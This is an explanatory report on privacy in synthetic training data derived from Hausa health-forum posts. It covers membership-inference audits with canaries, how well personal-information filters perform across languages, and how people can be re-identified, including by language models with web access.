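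The fifth step is membership inference, in which an attacker tries to tell whether the generator used a particular post, such as the nurse's. The attacker must already have the post, but learning that it was in the dataset can still reveal something sensitive, for example if everyone in the dataset has the same illness. Membership inference is also easier than reconstructing a record, so if a strong attacker can't tell whether the generator used a post, they probably can't recover its contents from the dialogues.

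Meeus and colleagues got their best results from a simple score based on pairs of words. They count how often each pair of adjacent words occurs in the synthetic text, and use the counts to estimate how likely one word is to follow another:

*P*(*b* after *a*) = (occurrences of "*a b*" + 1) ÷ (occurrences of *a* + *V*),

where *V* is the number of different words in the text. Adding 1 means that a pair that never occurs still has a small probability. Multiplying the probabilities along a canary gives its raw score. Ordinary wording raises the raw score of any canary, so they divide it by the canary's average score on text from four other generators, two that trained on the canary and two that didn't.

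### What the scores mean

Auditors often summarise the comparison as an AUC (area under the curve). The curve plots the share of inserted canaries that an attack catches against the share of held-out canaries that it wrongly flags, as the auditor lowers the score needed to count as a match. *Subgroup Membership Inference Audits of Differentially Private Synthetic Text* (Sun, Schlegel and colleagues, 2026) describes the AUC in a simpler, equivalent way, as the probability that a random record from the training data scores higher than a random record from outside it.

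An AUC of 0.5 is no better than tossing a coin, and 1 is perfect. With an AUC of 0.71, an attacker who compares one inserted canary with one held-out canary and guesses that the higher-scoring one was inserted will be right about 71 times in 100. An AUC of 0.71 does not mean that 71% of the records leaked, or that anyone could read 71% of their contents.

Because the AUC is an average, it can hide serious exposure of a few people. If an attack identifies 50 of 500 inserted canaries with certainty and can only guess about the other 450, its AUC is 0.55. Auditors therefore also report the true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate. They set the threshold so that 1% (sometimes 5%) of held-out canaries pass it, then count the share of inserted canaries that pass. At a 1% false-positive rate, this attack would catch about 11% of the inserted canaries, compared with 1% for guessing.

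The chance that a flagged person is actually in the dataset depends on what share of the people tested are in it, so neither measure gives that chance. Suppose an attack flags 10% of the people in a dataset, with a 1% false-positive rate. If the attacker tests 10,000 people and only 100 of them are in the dataset, the attack will flag 10 people correctly and 99 wrongly.

### Attacks that see only the synthetic text

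Meeus and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral-7B, an open model with about 7 billion parameters, on three English datasets: 43,296 excerpts from film reviews (SST-2), 120,000 news articles (AG News) and 100,000 pairs of sentences (SNLI). They used 1,000 canaries, inserted about half of them 12 times each, and had the model generate as many records as the original dataset contained. They assumed an attacker who couldn't query the fine-tuned model but, as a worst case, knew the rest of the private data and the training procedure.

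The best AUCs in the paper published at the machine-learning conference ICML were 0.74 for the film reviews, 0.68 for the news articles and 0.77 for the sentence pairs. An earlier preprint gave 0.71 and 0.66 for the first two datasets. At a 1% false-positive rate, the attack caught 10.4% of the inserted canaries in the film reviews and 5.0% in the news articles. Attacks on the fine-tuned model itself reached AUCs between 0.89 and nearly 1. Synthetic text therefore carries detectable traces of the training data, but much fainter ones than the model does.

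Meeus and colleagues measured this gap by varying the number of copies of each canary. In the film reviews, an attack on the synthetic text did about as well with 16 copies as an attack on the model did with two, so a canary had to occur about eight times as often to be equally exposed. At low false-positive rates, 16 copies when attacking the synthetic text were comparable to one when attacking the model. They therefore put the overall range at 8 to 16 times.

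Most people's posts appear in a dataset only once, so results for canaries with 12 or 16 copies may overstate the risk to them. Sun and colleagues tested real records that each appeared once. They fine-tuned a Llama model with about 1 billion parameters, without privacy protection, and attacked records that were unusual for their dataset. In three of four datasets, the AUC was still between 0.79 and 0.83, and the attack identified 34% to 61% of the records at a 5% false-positive rate. These figures come from the best of 32 scoring methods, chosen after seeing the results. A more realistic attack, with methods chosen in advance, reached an AUC of 0.76 to 0.79.

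A single record may have been easier to detect in this study because the datasets were small, with 604 to 5,102 records each. One post in 5,000 can affect a generator more than one in 100,000. If that is the reason, people who write in languages with little data face a higher risk from fine-tuning than the results of Meeus and colleagues suggest.

### Why strange canaries leave few traces

Auditors often test models with deliberately strange canaries, such as random sequences of digits or tokens, which a model can learn only by memorising them. Meeus and colleagues measured strangeness by perplexity, the exponential of a model's average loss per token. A perplexity of 100 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 100 equally likely tokens. Random sequences of tokens had a perplexity of about 100,000.

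As the canary's perplexity rose, attacks on the model kept improving, while attacks on the synthetic text improved at first and then fell back almost to guessing. A generator mostly picks likely tokens, and many developers exclude the least likely ones. If a canary begins with a string of unrelated words, a model asked for a health dialogue will almost never write that beginning, so it rarely reaches the point where it would reproduce the rest from memory. An attacker with access to the model can get around this by entering the opening words themselves.

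Meeus and colleagues therefore designed canaries with an ordinary opening and an unusual ending. A canary for the Kano audit could begin "My patient has had a fever since Monday and the clinic" and continue "lent its brass umbrella to the river". The generator will often start a dialogue with something like the first half. Because it has memorised the canary, it is then slightly more likely to use words from the second half.

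In their test of this design, all canaries had the same overall perplexity, and each inserted canary appeared 16 times. For the film reviews, the AUC was 0.67 for canaries with no ordinary opening, 0.76 with a 30-word ordinary opening and 0.74 for completely ordinary canaries. For the news articles, the highest AUC was 0.72, with a 20-word opening. It was 0.69 with no ordinary opening, 0.65 with a ten-word opening and 0.68 for completely ordinary canaries.

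The design helps, but not by much or in every case. At a 1% false-positive rate, other designs did better. Completely ordinary canaries did best for the film reviews (10.1% caught), and canaries without an ordinary opening did best for the news articles (8.9%). However, the 1% threshold depends on only about five of the roughly 500 held-out canaries, so small differences could be due to chance.

### Training an attack model on the output

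Counting word pairs can detect only a narrow kind of trace left by a canary. For example, a canary about a delayed propane delivery might make a generator write slightly more about railways without making any particular word pair noticeably more common. In *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*, Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues (2026) detect such faint traces by training another language model, the attack model, on the synthetic text. Small shifts across thousands of documents can add up in the attack model's parameters.

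The Google researchers fine-tuned Gemma 3 12B on about 465,000 Enron emails. For each type of canary, they made 6,000 examples, inserted half and held out the rest. They generated their own canaries by asking a Gemma model for a plausible internal email from an energy company around 2000, at different temperatures. Temperature controls how often a model picks unlikely tokens. At 0.8 the canaries read like normal office emails, and at 3 they quickly become a jumble of words from many languages. Making these canaries requires no access to the private emails.

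Mitchell and colleagues then had the fine-tuned model generate 100,000 emails and trained the attack model, a fresh copy of Gemma 3 12B, on those. The score for a canary *c* is

*s*(*c*) = log *P*(*c* | attack model) − log *P*(*c* | original Gemma).

Subtracting the second term corrects for canaries that Gemma would have found likely anyway.

The paper is inconsistent about the attack model's training data. The main text and appendix both describe training on the 100,000 generated emails alone, but the pseudo-code also includes the inserted canaries. That would ruin the test, because the attack model would have trained on the same canaries it is meant to detect. The pseudo-code is probably a mistake. When the original training data contained only three copies of each canary, the attack model detected just 2% to 3% of them at a 1% false-positive rate, and a model trained directly on the canaries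 for five rounds would almost certainly have detected far more.

With ten copies of each canary, the attack model caught many more of them than word-pair counts did:

| Type of canary | Caught by word-pair counts | Caught by attack model |
|---|---|---|
| Generated email, temperature 0.8 | 1.2% | 17.2% |
| Generated email, temperature 2 | 1.5% | 32.7% |
| Ordinary opening, unusual ending | 1.8% | 17.2% |
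| Real Enron email | 1.4% | 12.3% |
| Random tokens | 1.3% | 2.4% |

All figures are at a 1% false-positive rate, so the word-pair results are barely better than guessing. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Meeus and colleagues because Mitchell and colleagues ran the word-pair attack without the extra generators that make it stronger, though Mitchell and colleagues point out that extra generators should strengthen both attacks. The low result for random tokens agrees with the earlier finding that very strange canaries seldom affect the output.

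Mitchell and colleagues also tried to reconstruct text. They gave the attack model the first 50 tokens of a canary, had it generate the next ten, and counted how many endings were exactly or nearly right. Since some endings are easy to guess, they subtracted the same count for held-out canaries. A significant number remained, and it was highest for canaries written at temperature 0.8. The attack model was not trained on the canaries, so the information must have come from the generated emails.

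This is more serious than membership inference, because an attacker learns something new. In the Kano case, someone who knew how the nurse's post began might be able to recover what came next, such as the diagnosis. But in the test, the attacker had a long, exact opening and the generator had trained on ten copies of each canary, so the result doesn't show that someone could recover a post that appears once.

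### Releasing the data instead of the model

Anyone who has a fine-tuned model and the prompt can generate a synthetic dataset, so releasing only the dataset can't reveal more than releasing the model. Mitchell and colleagues measured the difference directly by using the same kind of score for both. For canaries generated at the highest temperature, the attack on the fine-tuned model separated inserted from held-out canaries perfectly, but with only the generated emails it detected 24% of the inserted ones at a 1% false-positive rate. Mitchell and colleagues found a substantial gap across canary types and conclude that keeping the model private gives significant protection.

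Protection probably depends on how much synthetic text the developer releases. Mitchell and colleagues generated about one email for every five in the training data and did not test other amounts. Meeus and colleagues varied the amount, and their word-pair attack improved as they generated more text, up to eight times the size of the original dataset. A developer who expands each seed into hundreds of examples gives an attacker far more text, relative to the original data, than either study did.

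### Lower bounds and clean results

A successful audit attack sets a lower bound on leakage. In Mitchell and colleagues' strongest result, an inserted canary was about 33 times as likely to pass the threshold as a held-out one (32.7% versus 1%). Ignoring sampling error, any mathematical limit on how much the canary's ten copies could change the output must therefore be at least a factor of 33. A better attack might show the true factor is higher. Only a guarantee built into the generation method, such as differential privacy, can provide an upper bound.

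An unsuccessful attack is much harder to interpret. An auditor who used only word-pair counts on the generated emails would have found almost nothing, but another attack on the same emails caught a third of the canaries. The choice of canary also matters. Meeus and colleagues measured an AUC of 0.53 when their SNLI canaries had one of the dataset's normal labels, and 0.77 when they had a label used only for canaries. Panda, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy Auditing of Large Language Models*, argue that basic canaries have generally led to weak attacks, and therefore to lower bounds on leakage that are well below the true amount.

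Mitchell and colleagues audited a small Gemma model that they had fine-tuned with very little of the random noise that differential privacy relies on. They consider leakage concerning when an audit catches roughly 75% of inserted canaries at a 25% false-positive rate. Results with every older type of canary stayed below that level, but some of their own canaries exceeded it. They call a low-leakage audit necessary but often insufficient for considering a model private.

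Average leakage can also be low even when a few people are at higher risk. In synthetic text generated with differential privacy, Sun and colleagues found that a tenth of the records accounted for roughly 40% of the remaining leakage. They could not use features such as length or rare words to predict which records would be exposed. The exposed records also changed from one generator to another, which is another reason to repeat an audit whenever the generator changes.

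A clean result still has some value. Amin and colleagues consider it quite informative if the audit also finds few actual matches and tests for the kinds of disclosure that matter in practice. The developer in Kano would have more reason to trust a clean result from several strong attacks than from one weak one.

Auditing Hausa dialogues raises a further difficulty, because Meeus and colleagues and Mitchell and colleagues worked with English text. If a model writes poor Hausa, its canaries may sound odd from the first word, and the generator will seldom begin a dialogue that way. The audit could then find no leakage simply because the canaries were bad. Holding back half of the real posts, as Amin and colleagues do, avoids the need to write canaries. But their test for personal details relies on software to find those details in the posts, so it will miss any Hausa names the software doesn't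 recognise.

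## How well do filters find personal information in different languages?

To keep personal details out of synthetic data, developers usually start with a filter, a program that searches text for details such as names and phone numbers and removes or replaces them. Filters are fairly good at finding email addresses in any language. They miss names much more often, and they tend to do worse in languages with little training text. When OpenAI (2026) tested its Privacy Filter on Hausa, the filter missed about one in five personal details.

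Suppose the Kano developer runs a filter on posts that contain 200 personal details. It flags 240 passages, of which 160 are personal details. Its recall, the share of personal details it finds, is 160 ÷ 200 = 0.80. Its precision, the share of flagged passages that are personal details, is 160 ÷ 240 = 0.67. Researchers often combine the two in a single score, F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which is 0.73 here. F1 weights precision and recall equally, but recall matters more for privacy because a missed phone number exposes somebody, while a false alarm only damages the text.

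### How detectors work

The simplest detector is a pattern, a rule that describes the format of a piece of personal information. For example, a pattern could match any 11-digit number that starts with 070, 080, 081, 090 or 091, which covers most Nigerian mobile numbers. Some identifiers also contain a checksum, a digit or two calculated from the others. Payment card numbers use the Luhn check. Starting from the right, the filter doubles every second digit, subtracts 9 from any result above 9, and checks that all the digits add up to a multiple of 10. Only one random number in ten passes, so the check removes most false alarms.

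Patterns cannot find names or diagnoses, and they miss numbers written in an unexpected way. *Common Corpus* (2025) describes a large multilingual training collection whose developers used Presidio, a free Microsoft tool that combines patterns with a tagger for names. With standard settings, Presidio recognised only 55% to 60% of the texts that contained phone numbers, because formats vary so much. The developers raised this to 85% by adding their own patterns.

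A named-entity tagger is a model trained on labelled text to mark the names of people, places and organisations. It uses the surrounding words, so it can recognise names that were not in its training data. Most taggers have only these few labels, and many were trained on news articles, which read very differently from a nurse's forum post.

Small dedicated classifiers work in a similar way but learn from text labelled for privacy. OpenAI's Privacy Filter has 1.5 billion parameters, but only 50 million are active at a time, so it can run on a laptop. It has eight categories: people, addresses, email addresses, phone numbers, web addresses, dates, account numbers, and secrets such as passwords. For each token, it estimates the probability of 33 labels. One label means ordinary text, and each category has four labels, for the beginning, middle and end of a detail and for a detail that is a single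 token long. The program then chooses the most probable valid sequence of labels. For example, the middle of a name can't directly follow ordinary text. Privacy Filter has no category for diagnoses, so it would leave the diagnosis in the Kano post.

*GLiNER2-PII* (Zaratiana, Lewis and Hurn-Maloney, 2026) describes an even smaller classifier, with 300 million parameters. It takes the category names as input, so users can change the categories without retraining the model. It learned 42 categories from 4,910 synthetic texts in seven European languages. The texts were synthetic because real collections of personal details are hard to share.

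A developer can also ask a general language model to list the personal details in a text. The prompt can describe any kind of detail, including illnesses, and the model needs no extra training. But language models are slow, and they sometimes return words that aren't in the text. *Strong Multilingual Privacy Tagging at Encoder Speed* (Graehl, 2026) tested several open models that fit on one large graphics card. These models gave invalid answers for 5% to 8% of texts and processed an estimated 2 to 15 tokens per second, compared with 2,744 for a dedicated classifier. Commercial models are more accurate, but a developer who uses one sends the unfiltered posts to another company.

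### Deleting, masking and replacing

Once a filter has found a name, such as "Aisha" in "Aisha's husband says she has stopped taking the tablets," the developer has to decide what to replace it with.

| Treatment | Result |
|---|---|
| Deletion | 's husband says she has stopped taking the tablets. |
| Masking | [NAME]'s husband says she has stopped taking the tablets. |
| Replacement | Zainab's husband says she has stopped taking the tablets. |

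Deleting personal information leaves broken sentences, and a generator trained on them may write broken sentences too. Masking it keeps the sentence structure and shows readers where something is missing. But the generator may copy the masks, and a chatbot trained on the resulting dialogues could call a patient "[NAME]".

Replacing identifiers keeps the text natural. *The German Commons* (2025), which documents 154 billion tokens of openly licensed German text, describes replacing each identifier with generic information so that sentences stay intact. *Common Corpus* uses invented but realistic values. Realistic values also offer some protection when the filter misses a name. Any name left in a masked text is obviously real, but a reader can't easily pick out a real name among invented ones.

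Replacing personal details takes more care, though. An invented phone number may belong to somebody. In a post about an illness, each person needs the same substitute throughout, or readers lose track of who is ill. Hausa marks gender on the pronouns that go with verbs, so replacing a woman's name with a man's makes the text ungrammatical.

### Filtering before and after generation

A developer can filter the seeds, the generated text or both. Filtering the seeds keeps personal details out of the prompt but doesn't stop the generator from producing details it has memorised. Filtering the output can catch memorised details, but it will also flag every invented patient in the dialogues, because the text doesn't show which people are real. The developer can replace all phone numbers in the output, real or not, and compare the flagged names with those in the seeds.

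If a filter doesn't recognise a Hausa name in a post, it probably won't recognise the name in a dialogue generated from that post, so running the same filter on both is of limited use. A second pass may help more when the developer generates English dialogues from Hausa posts, because the filter may find details in English that it missed in Hausa.

The documentation for large open collections describes much lighter filtering. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) describes a collection of 15 trillion tokens of English web text. Its filters remove only two kinds of personal details, email addresses and public IP addresses (the numbers that identify devices on the internet). *FineWeb2* (2025) adapts the same pipeline to other languages, starting with the 60% of web documents that the English collection had excluded. According to *EngGPT2* (2026), which describes a language model trained on five of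 those languages, names and phone numbers may still be present, and people can use a form to request removal of their details.

The German collection's filter covers email addresses, phone numbers, IP addresses, web addresses, and payment card and bank account numbers. The *Common Corpus* filter covers the same items except payment card numbers. The documentation for these collections doesn't mention removing people's names from any of them. There is a good reason not to remove every name, since that would include the names of authors and presidents. But a developer who takes seeds from such a collection should assume that it still contains patients' names and diagnoses.

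### A test in 25 languages

Vats, Agrawal and colleagues (2026), in *REDACT*, compared five detectors across an unusually wide range of languages and personal details. They had a language model write 13,427 records, such as emails, chat transcripts and log entries, containing invented personal details of 51 types in 25 languages. They ran the detectors on 1,000 of the records, 40 in each language. The most sensitive group of details includes religion, health, ethnicity, sexual orientation, criminal history and date of birth.

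| Detector | Kind | F1, all details | Recall, most sensitive details |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presidio | Patterns and name tagger | 0.195 | 0.07 |
| GLiNER | Small classifier | 0.320 | 0.42 |
| OpenAI Privacy Filter | Small classifier | 0.512 | 0.57 |
| GPT-4.1 | Prompted language model | 0.597 | 0.74 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Prompted language model | 0.636 | 0.77 |

Claude and GPT-4.1 led in all 25 languages, and Presidio came last in every one. The gap was also large for shortened details, such as initials or the last four digits of a number. Claude found 84% of these, GPT-4.1 found 78% and Presidio found 2%. Both language models now have successors, which may do better.

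Presidio's low scores partly reflect which types of personal information were tested, since a tool with no rule for religion can't detect it. Vats and colleagues also counted a detection as correct only if it had the right type. A filter that mistakes an identity number for a phone number still removes it, so F1 understates how much the filters protect people. Privacy Filter's recall of 0.57 overstates its protection, because much of that score came from its broad label for account numbers, and it had difficulty with categories such as religion.

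Vats and colleagues suggest that the language models may have done well on sensitive details because synthetic text states them clearly. A generated record may say "Religion: Catholic", while a real forum post is more likely to mention a saint's day or a mosque. Their checks suggest that the labels are reliable. Two people reviewed 510 details and agreed with the labelled type and position in 99.1% of cases. In a separate check of 25 records, under 3.3% of details lacked a label.

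The 25 languages include Arabic and Hindi but none native to sub-Saharan Africa, so the results say little about Hausa.

### Privacy Filter in Hausa and Turkish

OpenAI tested Privacy Filter in 13 languages, including Hausa, that the filter's training covered little or not at all. OpenAI's own language models wrote the test texts, which contained personal details. On 941 Hausa examples, the filter had a recall of 0.801 and a precision of 0.720, the lowest of any language on both measures. The next lowest recall was 0.853, for Western Punjabi, and the highest was 0.931, for Portuguese.

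This test has no English results to compare with. For that, OpenAI used short examples in which a phrase such as "This is my home landline number" comes just before the detail. The format was the same in 12 languages, though Hausa was not one of them. English had a recall of 0.956 and Turkish, the lowest, had 0.715. If recall is the share of identifiers found, the number missed out of 100,000 is

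100,000 × (1 − 0.956) = 4,400 in English and

100,000 × (1 − 0.715) = 28,500 in Turkish.

The same filter would therefore leave more than six times as many details in the Turkish text. It would probably do no better in Hausa than in Turkish, because Turkish had a recall of 0.883 in the test that included both languages. If each of the Kano developer's 50,000 posts contains one name and one phone number, even a filter with a recall of 0.801 would miss about 19,900 of those 100,000 details.

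The English figure may be too high. Elsewhere in the document, OpenAI gives an overall recall of 0.863 for what appears to be the same set of 1,181 English examples. At that recall, the filter would miss 13,700 English identifiers, about half as many as in Turkish. OpenAI doesn't explain the difference, but it may have counted tokens in one case and whole details in the other.

Detection also depends on where the explanatory phrase appears. In English, Privacy Filter found 92% of phone numbers when the phrase came first, 57% when it came afterwards and 32% when there was none. It found only 41% of addresses even when the phrase came first. The filter has little context for recognizing a phone number that a nurse types on its own line at the end of a post. OpenAI warns that the filter may miss names that are uncommon, follow regional conventions or include many honorifics, and says it should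 be only one of several safeguards.

### Why scores from different tests don't compare

Developers of several newer systems report better results, but most of them chose the test themselves. *An Evaluation Study of Hybrid Methods for Multilingual PII Detection* (Rajgarhia, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes RECAP, a system for 13 combinations of language and country, such as Hindi in India and Portuguese in Brazil. RECAP uses country-specific patterns to find structured details such as identity numbers, and GPT-4o to find names, addresses, usernames and passwords. If several patterns match the same number, GPT-4o picks the label that best fits the context. In a final step, RECAP removes overlapping labels and uses GPT-4o to check short numbers such as ages.

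These steps raised the average F1 from 0.511 to 0.657. GPT-4o alone scored 0.558 and ordinary name taggers scored 0.360, though the taggers had no labels for most of the details in the test. RECAP's recall was still only 0.605, and 0.453 in Vietnamese. The test required the exact start and end of each detail, so RECAP may have found some of the missed details but marked them a character too short.

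Graehl, at the translation company RWS, trained a classifier for 35 languages. People had labelled about half of the training examples, and commercial language models had labelled the rest. On human-labelled text in seven languages, the classifier reached an F1 of 0.882, compared with 0.691 for GLiNER2-PII and 0.614 for Presidio. This is a better test than most because people labelled the text. However, adding human-labelled collections to the training data raised the classifier's score on this test by ten points and barely changed its score on text labelled by language models, so part of its lead comes from having learned how those collections label personal information. Graehl also used the seven-language test to choose the final version of the model. On text labelled by a language model, which was not used for that choice, the score was 0.799.

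Presidio scored 0.614 in this test and 0.195 in REDACT. Some of the difference must come from how the tests were run. Graehl gave full credit for removing a detail under the wrong label, set Presidio up for each language, and left out types of detail that a collection didn't label.

Scores can differ even on the same dataset. Three groups tested Privacy Filter on SPY, a collection of English medical and legal questions with synthetic personal details. OpenAI scored individual tokens and reported an F1 of 0.545. Uppala (2026), in *OpenAI Privacy Filter*, counted a detail only if the filter marked exactly where it began and ended, and measured 0.464 on the medical questions and 0.453 on the legal ones. Zaratiana and colleagues also required the right label and, using 100 documents of each kind, measured 0.386 on medical and 0.360 on legal. Their own model averaged 0.471.

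SPY also handles third parties poorly, because it labels only details about the person asking the question, as OpenAI points out. If the nurse's post were in SPY, a filter would lose points for removing the patient's name. Privacy Filter's F1 rose from 0.545 to 0.962 after it was trained on a tenth of SPY's training data, probably in part because it learned to leave other people's details alone.

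RECAP, GLiNER2-PII, the RWS classifier and *Meddies-PII* (2026), a newer system for clinical text, each came first in the results reported by their own developers. Most of the tests also use invented details, which are likely to be tidier than real ones. A developer can use the tests to rule out a weak filter, but would need to label some Kano forum posts to estimate recall on them reliably.

### What filters missed in a real web dataset

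Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025), in *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*, checked what personal information remained in DataComp CommonPool, a dataset of 12.8 billion web images with captions. Users had already downloaded it and its smaller versions more than 2 million times. Its makers' main privacy measure was a program that finds faces so that the download tool can blur them.

The researchers downloaded a random 0.1% of the dataset, or 12.8 million samples. They used software to read any text inside the images, then ran Presidio and keyword searches over that text and the captions. Because Presidio often flagged random numbers as identifiers, they checked the flagged samples by hand and counted only those they could confirm.

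The researchers found payment cards, driving licences, passports, US social security numbers and birth certificates. A search for résumés and cover letters produced 3,634 images, of which 805 showed legible documents that were not obviously fake. For 168 of these, the researchers found an online profile or news article that matched on at least three points, such as job title, city and graduation year. Scaling up to the whole dataset gives an estimate of 136,000 to 200,000 such documents. Some also contained other people's details, including referees' contact information and children's birth dates.

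To test the face detection, Hong and colleagues ran a commercial face detector on 100,000 random images. It found faces in 1,445 images where the original program had found none, and the researchers confirmed that 854 of these showed real people. In the full dataset, that amounts to between 100 million and 119 million images with unblurred faces. Most of the faces were small and low quality, so many would be hard to recognise, but some were clear.

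Both estimates are probably too low. The second face detector also misses some faces, and the researchers analysed only English text, so they would not have counted a résumé in Hausa. Their most useful finding for text filters is that the most sensitive details, such as passport numbers, were in writing inside the pictures, which nobody had checked. The makers of CommonPool had filtered the pictures for faces. Hong and colleagues also cite research suggesting that removing some personal details can lead a model to memorise the ones that remain.

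### Why tools built on English fail elsewhere

Names are the hardest for filters to find. Averaged over five English datasets, Uppala's F1 scores for Privacy Filter were 0.78 for email addresses and 0.76 for phone numbers, but only 0.40 for people's names. Email addresses look much the same everywhere, while names follow local customs. In northern Nigeria, many people use their home town as a surname, such as the politician Aminu Kano. A tagger trained on English news could easily label "Kano" as a city and leave "Aminu" in the text. Other Hausa names are ordinary words or refer to the day of birth. Forum users often skip the capital letters that help identify names, and Hausa in Arabic script has no capitals.

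*Scalable multilingual PII annotation for responsible AI in LLMs* (2025) notes that word forms and scripts also make personal information harder to find. The possessive form of the Finnish name Matti is Matin, so a search for "Matti" misses it. Chinese and Japanese put no spaces between words, so a token can include the end of a name and the start of the next word. In an early check, Graehl found that only 92% of labelled details began and ended at token boundaries. A small additional model that could move each boundary by one character recovered some of the rest.

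Identity numbers differ by country, so a pattern written for one country can fail in another. A pattern for US social security numbers, which have nine digits, will miss Nigerian national identification numbers and Nigerian mobile numbers, which both have 11.

Mixed-language text is common in places like Kano, where a nurse may write in Hausa but use English for drugs and diagnoses. A pipeline that first identifies the language and then picks a filter can apply only one language's filter to such a note. Vats and colleagues included mixed-language records in their benchmark but have not yet measured how much the mixing itself affects detection. Graehl lists as an open question whether a tagger still finds a name that is unusual for the surrounding language.

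Filters seem to do worse in some languages more because of a shortage of training data than because of anything inherent in the languages. Uppala tested whether Privacy Filter does worse in scripts whose words split into more tokens, and found no consistent link. Its F1 for names was 0.268 in Hindi and 0.038 in Persian, although Hindi words split into more tokens. These low scores exaggerate the problem, because the test mainly measures names in general reference text and Privacy Filter is meant for private individuals. In *MultiGraSCCo* (2026), models trained on labelled data in each of nine languages, including Arabic, Persian and Turkish, did almost equally well in all of them. F1 was between 0.93 and 0.95 for direct identifiers in health records, but only 0.77 to 0.82 for quasi-identifiers, which can still identify a person after names are removed.

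Filters may need only a modest amount of labelled data. With 100 labelled examples in French, German or Spanish, Uppala trained a general multilingual model that outscored Privacy Filter, for example by 0.828 to 0.601 in German. The comparison favours the new model because it got credit for any overlap with a personal detail, while Privacy Filter had to match the detail exactly. All three languages have far more text online than Hausa, so 100 Hausa examples might achieve less.

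### The cost of deleting too much

A developer can make most filters more cautious by lowering the confidence needed to flag a passage. This raises recall but also removes more ordinary text, and filters for languages with little data already remove a lot of it. By OpenAI's figures for Hausa, a filter that found 80,100 of 100,000 real details would flag about 111,000 passages, and about 31,000 of those would be false alarms. The same calculation for Portuguese gives about 6,500 false alarms.

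Developers can discard every English document that contains a flagged passage and still have trillions of tokens. In Hausa, the same rule could remove a large part of the available health-related text, since people asking for medical advice usually describe somebody. Graehl warns that over-redaction can itself be a serious harm when it leaves records that nobody can interpret correctly.

The words removed by mistake are also likely to be local place names, honorifics and ordinary words that double as names, which a Hausa model has few chances to learn. A tagger trained on the filtered text would be worse at recognising Hausa names. Replacing names instead of deleting them avoids much of this loss if the substitutes come from a varied list of Hausa names and not from an English list.

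The Kano developer can measure both problems before choosing a setting. Hausa speakers with permission to see the posts could label a random sample containing about 400 personal details. If the filter finds 80% of them, its true recall is probably between 76% and 84%. The developer can also use the sample to see which ordinary words the filter removes, and then train a better filter on the labelled posts.

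## Can people be identified after their names are removed?

Removing names often isn't enough, because a combination of ordinary details may fit only one person. If a post describes a 34-year-old tailor from a village with only one tailor, a reader can identify that person without a name. Language models have made identification easier, because they can work out details that a text only hints at and compare them with public web pages. Even a filter that caught every name in the Kano posts would leave these clues.

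### How a few details single someone out

In 1997 the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney used the postcode, sex and date of birth of the governor of Massachusetts to find his record in a medical dataset that had no names. Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye (2025), in *A scaling law to model the effectiveness of identification techniques*, credit her with making this method famous. Sweeney later estimated that the same three details single out about 87% of people in the United States.

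Each extra detail shrinks the group of people who fit. Suppose a post in a language with 50,000 speakers mentions a district where 1% of them live, a trade that 2% of them practise and an illness that 10% of them have. The expected number of speakers who fit all three is

50,000 × 0.01 × 0.02 × 0.10 = 1.

For a language with 50 million speakers, the same shares give

50,000,000 × 0.01 × 0.02 × 0.10 = 1,000.

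Multiplying the shares assumes that the details are independent, meaning that where someone lives is unrelated to their trade or health. In practice, such details are often related. If the trade is tailoring and 20% of people in the district are tailors, ten people in the smaller group fit instead of one. If tailors rarely live there, the patient is more likely to be the only match.

An expected count of one also doesn't guarantee that the patient is alone, because others may fit by chance. If an attacker picks at random among everyone who fits, the model of Rocher and colleagues gives the average chance of picking the right person as

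(1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*) ÷ (*np*),

where *n* is the population and *p* is the share of people with that combination of details. Here *p* is 0.00002, so the chance is 63% among 50,000 speakers and 0.1% among 50 million. Removing the same words from both posts therefore protects the speaker of the small language far less. A developer who tests a redaction rule on English and then applies it to every language could easily miss this.

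The risk of identification depends on the size of the smallest group to which an attacker can narrow the search. Knowing that someone speaks Hausa reveals little because the language has so many speakers, but knowing their village may narrow the search to a few thousand residents. *A Game Theoretic Framework for Analyzing Re-Identification Risk* explains that a hospital following the standard "Safe Harbor" method in American health-privacy rules may release the first three digits of a postcode only if the area has at least 20,000 inhabitants. A developer could set a similar minimum population for places named in seed text.

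Including only some of the speakers in a dataset offers limited protection. An attacker who finds a matching record can't be sure it belongs to the person they are looking for, but *Estimating the success of re-identifications in incomplete datasets using generative models* describes a way to calculate how likely the match is to be right, even if most people are missing from the data.

### Details that nobody stated

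People also reveal things about themselves without meaning to. Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Memorization*, give the example of a comment about waiting at a junction to make a "hook turn". GPT-4 correctly placed the writer in Melbourne, where drivers use this manoeuvre.

Researchers read 520 public Reddit profiles and labelled attributes such as age, income and location. GPT-4's first guess agreed with about 85% of the labels. The researchers then used a commercial tool to remove places, ages, organisations and other identifying words. GPT-4 still got the location right about 55% of the time, down from 86%. The tool worked best on details people had stated openly. Accuracy fell by 41 percentage points for the labels the researchers had found easiest to work out, but by only 8 points for the hardest. The labels were the researchers' own conclusions and could be wrong, so these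 scores measure how often GPT-4 agreed with a careful human reader.

Later systems inferred far more about each person. *Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents* (2025) reports an average of 86 attributes per Reddit user. Many of these may be trivial, but a few rare ones can be enough to identify someone.

### From details to named people

The next step is to connect the details to a name. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked to their own LinkedIn profiles. The researchers removed names, links and other direct identifiers from a summary of each user's posts, then asked a language model with web access who the person was. The model named 226 correctly (67%) and 25 wrongly, and gave no answer for nearly all the rest. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

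In a larger test, they tried to match 987 LinkedIn profiles to accounts among about 89,000 Hacker News users. When they set the system to withhold uncertain matches so that 99% of the matches it gave were right, it found 45% of the accounts. An older method without language models found 0.1%. Adding more candidates gave surprisingly little protection. When 90% of the matches had to be right, the share of accounts found fell only from 68% among 1,000 candidates to 55% among 89,000. Having 89 times as many candidates would matter much more in the calculation for small languages, because that example used only three details and years of forum comments contain many more.

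People are much easier to identify when more of their text is available. Lermen and colleagues also split each Reddit user's film discussions into two artificial accounts and tried to match them. At the 90% standard, they matched 3% of users who had mentioned one film in both accounts and 48% of those who had mentioned ten or more. The Kano developer can therefore reduce the risk by removing usernames and anything else that links a nurse's posts to each other.

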